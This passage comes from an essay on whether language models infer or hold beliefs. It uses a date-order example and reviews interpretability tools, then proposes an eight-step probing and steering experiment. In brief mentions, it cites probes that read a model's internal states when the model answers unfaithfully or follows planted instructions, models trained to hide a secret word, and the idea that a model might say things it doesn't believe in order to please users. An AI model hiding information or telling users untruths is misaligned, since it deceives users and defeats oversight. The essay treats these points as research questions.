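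Højer objects to the word "reasoning" because researchers apply it to any output that looks like a series of steps, whatever produced the output. He proposes a second measure alongside the one for rewording. If a logical rule leads from x to y, a model should give y a probability of at least 1 − δ after x:

κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ

If a model continues the text "If the writer is British, the day comes first. The writer is British. So what comes first is the" with "day" 97% of the time, its δ for that case is 0.03. The same should hold for any other subject and wording.

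Højer adds that even a good score would show only how stable the model's probabilities are. But psychologists have long known that people change their choices when a question's wording changes and its content doesn't, so if reasoning required full consistency under rewording, people wouldn't qualify either. If approximate consistency were enough, a model could qualify, and δ would measure how close it came to full consistency.

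### Which disagreements are about facts?

Højer writes that models infer but don't reason, while Gottlieb and colleagues hold that if models think, they don't infer. Højer uses "infer" in the statistical sense, but Gottlieb and colleagues use it to mean moving from one thought to another in a way that reasons can change. Both could therefore accept the same description of what happens inside a model.

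| Question | Fact or word? |
|---|---|
| Do a model's answers follow reasons in new combinations, or only familiar words? | Fact |
| Does a state formed during the conversation cause the change of answer? | Fact |
| Does the model apply the same rule whatever the subject? | Fact |
| Must a thinker take the premises to support the conclusion? | Mostly word |
| Does recognising a resemblance count as inference? | Mostly word |
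| Can a state be a belief if it leaves the weights unchanged? | Partly both |

Suppose a model handled the two messages about the phone and many more like them, and researchers could trace its change of answer to a state representing the writer's date order. Rothschild would say the model infers, and Buckner's account would probably count this as inference too. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would also ask whether the model applied a general rule, which is a further empirical question.

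Boghossian would still ask whether the model takes the writer's nationality to support the answer. Floridi and colleagues would probably still say that the model lacks experience of the world, and Gottlieb and colleagues that its weights hadn't changed. Their objections don't dispute what the model did, only whether it is enough to count as "inference".

If the model gave the same answer to both messages, the disagreement would be smaller. Rothschild could still say that the model infers well on other subjects, but not that it inferred the date order here. The text-completion view would then explain the original switch to "Friday" well, because "British" and day-first dates go together in the training text.

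The question about beliefs is partly factual because beliefs have particular functions. A person who believes that the writer is British can combine this with what they know about phones, use it to answer a question about spelling, and give it up on learning that the writer is from Ohio. The factual part is whether a model's temporary state can be used and revised in all these ways. If it can, but then disappears, whether to call it a "belief" depends on how we use the word.

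## What experiments could settle the question?

The facts still in dispute are mostly about states: whether a model forms one that stands for the user's date order, and whether it uses and revises that state as a person uses a belief. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a general way to look for such states, which he calls thought logging. A thought logger would take the full computational description of an AI system and print a running list of what it believes, supposes and wants. For the date question, a log in his format might read:

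- Judge (credence 0.7): this user writes the month first.
- Judge: 05/06/2026 is 6 May.
- Goal: I name the weekday of that date.
- Action: I write "Wednesday".

The assumption would appear between the first two lines of the log. In the first line, the date has a credence (degree of belief) of 0.7, but from the second line on it is used as if it were certain.

Chalmers argues that finding concepts inside a model is not enough to settle the question. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Finding a whole proposition is not enough either, because a system can believe a proposition, suppose it or want it to be true. A model might represent "the day comes first" because it takes the user to write dates that way, because the user said "suppose the day comes first", or because the user wants software that prints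 dates in that order. The model has assumed something about the user's date only in the first case.

He expects the work to take decades. To avoid having to settle first whether AI systems have minds, he suggests looking for generalised attitudes. Even a thermostat has these in some sense, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. He also notes that theories of what a state represents rely on two kinds of evidence, information (what the state correlates with) and use (what the state causes). Most philosophers doubt that either is enough alone.

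### Four standards for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for identifying an internal representation that marks a sentence as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. A representation can meet these standards to varying degrees.

Accuracy requires the tag to be right about things the model should know, since true beliefs are supposed to explain why models do well. But in any list of settled facts, truth goes along with other properties, such as being easy to check online, that the tag could be tracking instead. Herrmann and Levinstein tested a published probe trained only on sentences without negation, such as "Penguins can fly". When they added sentences like "Penguins cannot fly", its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

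Coherence requires the tags to be consistent with each other. A model that tags "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true should also tag "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true. Testers can check this without knowing the facts, but tags that tracked what most Westerners believe would also be fairly coherent.

Uniformity requires one way of reading the tag to work for every subject, so that a probe trained on cities also works on plants. This matters mainly because investigators want to read beliefs on questions they can't already answer. There is weak evidence against uniformity, since the direction that marks truth seems to differ between positively and negatively worded statements about cities.

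The use criterion requires the model to rely on the tag. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella into the rain, and an experimenter pushes its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends a newspaper, it was probably using that state. But nobody knows the model's overall method, so it's often unclear how changing a belief should affect its answers.

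The standards for truth tags also apply to date orders, with one exception. The bare question has no correct reading, so testers have to measure accuracy on messages where something else shows which order is correct.

### Representations and dispositions

To decide whether a model has beliefs, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* whether it represents the world and whether it is stably disposed to act on what it represents. They are confident that language models represent the world. They argue that the models meet, to different degrees, five conditions that philosophers have proposed for representation: a state should carry information, cause behaviour, support ordinary patterns of reasoning, share the structure of what it represents, and result from some process of selection.

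Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could identify from its internal states whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. But a probe could have recovered the list of moves and computed the board itself, even if the network did not represent the board. Researchers therefore edited the internal state for a square, and the network's moves changed to fit the altered board. However, Goldstein and Levinstein report that the network may use thousands of narrow rules to get from board to move.

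These experiments leave the question about action open. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if beliefs best explain its behaviour, so they may doubt that a model has beliefs when small changes in the prompt change its behaviour. Representationalists require internal states with the right causal role, so they may have the same doubt if those states don't steadily guide behaviour. Agents that plan and carry out long programming jobs are evidence that models do have beliefs, although their goals come from the user and each session starts with no memory of earlier ones.

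Goldstein and Levinstein consider two replies to the worry about instability. The first is that each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs, so an assumption about a date has to last only as long as the conversation. The second is that the model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say what it doesn't believe. An experiment on the date question can test the first reply fairly directly, but testing the second requires examining the model's internal states as well as its answers.

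### What each tool can prove

A probe can prove that information is present but not that the model uses it, as the imaginary board-calculating probe shows. A probe may also have learned to detect something that only correlates with its intended target. For example, a probe for date order trained on letters from London and New York might be detecting differences in spelling instead.

Propositional probes are meant to extract whole statements from a model's internal state. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) aimed to turn "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." into WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). As Chalmers explains the method, separate probes find the names and, say, the countries in a text, and another probe determines which name the model has linked to which country. Linked items share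 values in one part of the internal state. Detecting the concepts alone would not show who lives where, because "Greg", "Laura", "Italy" and "France" could all be active in either case.

The probes were trained on simple template sentences but still worked when Feng and colleagues rewrote the texts as short stories or translated them into Spanish. In three settings where models answered unfaithfully, including gender bias and instructions planted in the text, the decoded propositions still matched the text. This is useful for monitoring, but it could also make a probe misleading, because the probe could decode DateOrder(user, day-first) from a model that goes on to answer "Wednesday". The method has also only been tested in a closed world, with a fixed list of possible properties.

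Steering can prove that changing a state changes the output, but it may change several things at once. A direction found by subtracting a model's activations on American messages from those on British ones probably carries date order, spelling and temperature units together. Steering may also need to be strong enough to disrupt the model. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method of studying altered models that worked best when steering pushed the model close to incoherence, and answers produced in that condition are weak evidence about normal operation. Editing a model's weights can also change less than it appears to. Chalmers describes experiments in which an edited model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and advised people to fly there to see it, but still didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower".

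Karvonen and colleagues' own tool is a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal states. They insert a state v into the answering model at a placeholder token, whose own state is h:

new h = h + (length of h) × v / (length of v)

If h has length 10 and v has length 4, the formula adds 2.5 times v, so states from any source are added at the same strength. The answering model, or activation oracle, is trained on about a million examples, including yes/no questions and tasks where it guesses the words around a passage from the passage's states. In one test on models that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading internal states.

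So the oracle was usually wrong, and it rarely expresses uncertainty because nobody trained it to. On the date question, an oracle may also recover the input text from the states and answer from that. Each oracle in these experiments started as a copy of the model it examines, so it might recover "05/06/2026", apply the default they share and report "6 May", whether or not the examined model had settled on a date. Further training on a model's states can also leave an oracle unable to report particular concepts, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found.

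Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two models. One describes a language model's internal state in words, and the other rebuilds the state from those words alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match, so nobody has to supply correct descriptions. But a description with invented details may still produce a close match. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that these descriptions contain verifiably false claims about the text the model was reading, at a rate that doesn't fall with training. For example, the description "The user, a teacher in Leeds, means 5 June" might be right about June and wrong about everything else. The tool is good for suggesting what to look for, but other methods have to confirm it.

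### An experiment on 05/06/2026

Nobody appears to have run the following experiment. It requires access to a model's internal states, so outside researchers would use an open-weight model. They would turn off its reasoning trace so that it doesn't write out any interpretation of the date.

1. **Choose the dates.** For 2026, 132 strings like 05/06/2026 name two different dates, depending on the order. Twelve of them, such as 01/07/2026, fall on the same weekday either way, which leaves 120. The experimenter writes both dates out in words and keeps the strings for which the model knows both weekdays.

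2. **Find the state.** The experimenter trains a probe on messages where a clue settles the order, such as an earlier date with the number 25 in it or the sentence "I always put the day first". Half the writers in each group should be British and half American, so that nationality can't stand in for date order. The probe then has to work on a kind of clue that it never saw in training. After that, the experimenter applies it to questions with no clue at all. Its reading should rise and fall with the probability the model gives to the month-first weekday as harmless details of the message vary. *Latent Causal Probing* (2024) sets out formally why a model may learn such a state.

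3. **Change the state.** With the text unchanged, the experimenter pushes the state from month-first to day-first. The weekday should change in the right way for each date: 05/06 from Wednesday to Friday, 01/03 from Saturday to Sunday, 03/10 from Tuesday to Saturday. A push that merely favoured the word "Friday" would be right for only 20 of the 120 dates.

4. **Check that other answers stay fixed.** "5 June 2026" in words should still be a Friday, and 06/13/2026, which can only be month-first, should still be a Saturday. The model should not start writing "flavour" or giving oven temperatures in Celsius. A random push of the same size should not produce the result of step 3.

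5. **See whether later dates follow.** The user writes "My appointment is on 05/06/2026", and the experimenter fixes the reply as "Noted", which contains no date to copy. The experimenter changes the state only at the tokens of that first date. The user then asks what weekday 03/10/2026 is. "Saturday" would suggest an assumption about how this user writes. If the answer stays "Tuesday", the state was a reading of one date and nothing more.

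6. **Give a reason against the reading.** In a fresh conversation, without steering, the user adds that the appointment comes after their exams, which finish on 20 May. That rules out 6 May. In a control version the exams finish on 20 April, which rules out neither date. Both sentences put the day before the month, so this British habit can't explain a difference between them. The probe should move to day-first after "20 May" but not after "20 April", and it should do so before the model starts its answer.

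7. **Block the change.** A state can change before the answer without causing it. The experimenter therefore repeats step 6 while holding the state at month-first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reason raises "Friday" from 10% to 90%, but only to 26% when the state can't move. Then (90 − 26)/(90 − 10), or 80%, of the effect depended on the state.

8. **Separate assuming from supposing.** The user asks, "Suppose I put the day first. What weekday would it be?" and then says, "Put it in my calendar." If the model had been taking the month to come first, it should answer "Friday" and then either write 6 May or ask. A model that writes 5 June may have taken the question as a hint, so the experimenter also needs a version in which the user says that the question was only out of curiosity.

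A failure at step 2 would prove little unless the experimenter had tried several layers and every token, because simple probes detect only simple patterns. In step 6, the experimenter would need to test many different reasons, not just exams.

### What the three views predict

The text-completion column describes the pure text-completer, which has no state for the date order.

| Result | Text completion | Association | Inference |
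|---|---|---|---|
| A state carries the order when no clue is given | No | Yes | Yes |
| Changing it gives the right weekday for each date | No | Yes, if the links run through the date order | Yes |
| Spelling and recipes stay the same | No state to change | Perhaps not, if the links are to "British" | Yes |
| A later date follows, with no text to copy | No | Possibly | Yes |
| "20 May" changes the state and "20 April" doesn't | No | No, because the sentences are so alike | Yes |
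| Holding the state still blocks the reason | No state to hold | No effect to block | Mostly |

The tests in the top two rows mainly address the text-completion view, while the exam-date test separates association from inference. A model could easily pass the former and fail the latter. It would then have an unstated assumption about date order that it couldn't give up when given a reason to.

A supporter of the text-completion view could still describe every "Yes" in the last column as good prediction, but would then disagree with the inference view only about terminology.

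### Disputes that would remain

Interpretationists and representationalists would weigh the same results differently. An interpretationist cares whether the weekdays, calendar entries and corrections fit together, and doesn't directly care where the model stores the date order. For a representationalist, steps 3 and 7 matter most. If a model behaved consistently but nobody could find the state that stores the date order, an interpretationist could credit it with an assumption while a representationalist withheld judgment.

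Some philosophers also think belief requires experience. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses Eric Schwitzgebel's view that believing something is partly a matter of being disposed to feel certain ways. For example, someone who believes the appointment is on Wednesday would feel surprised to find the door locked that day. Changing a model's internal state and checking which weekday it gives can't show whether it would feel anything. *AI Wellbeing* questions the experience requirement because dispositions to think and act seem to explain belief as well without it, but that is an argument about theories of belief, not something an experiment could show.

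According to the most popular theories of content, what a state represents depends partly on the system's surroundings. Two models with identical internals could then represent different things, and no probe would detect the difference. Chalmers suggests that for most purposes researchers can describe a state in ways that don't depend on the system's surroundings.

He also thinks that "belief" could refer to any of several related notions, and that disputes over which one is really belief are therefore at least partly about the word.
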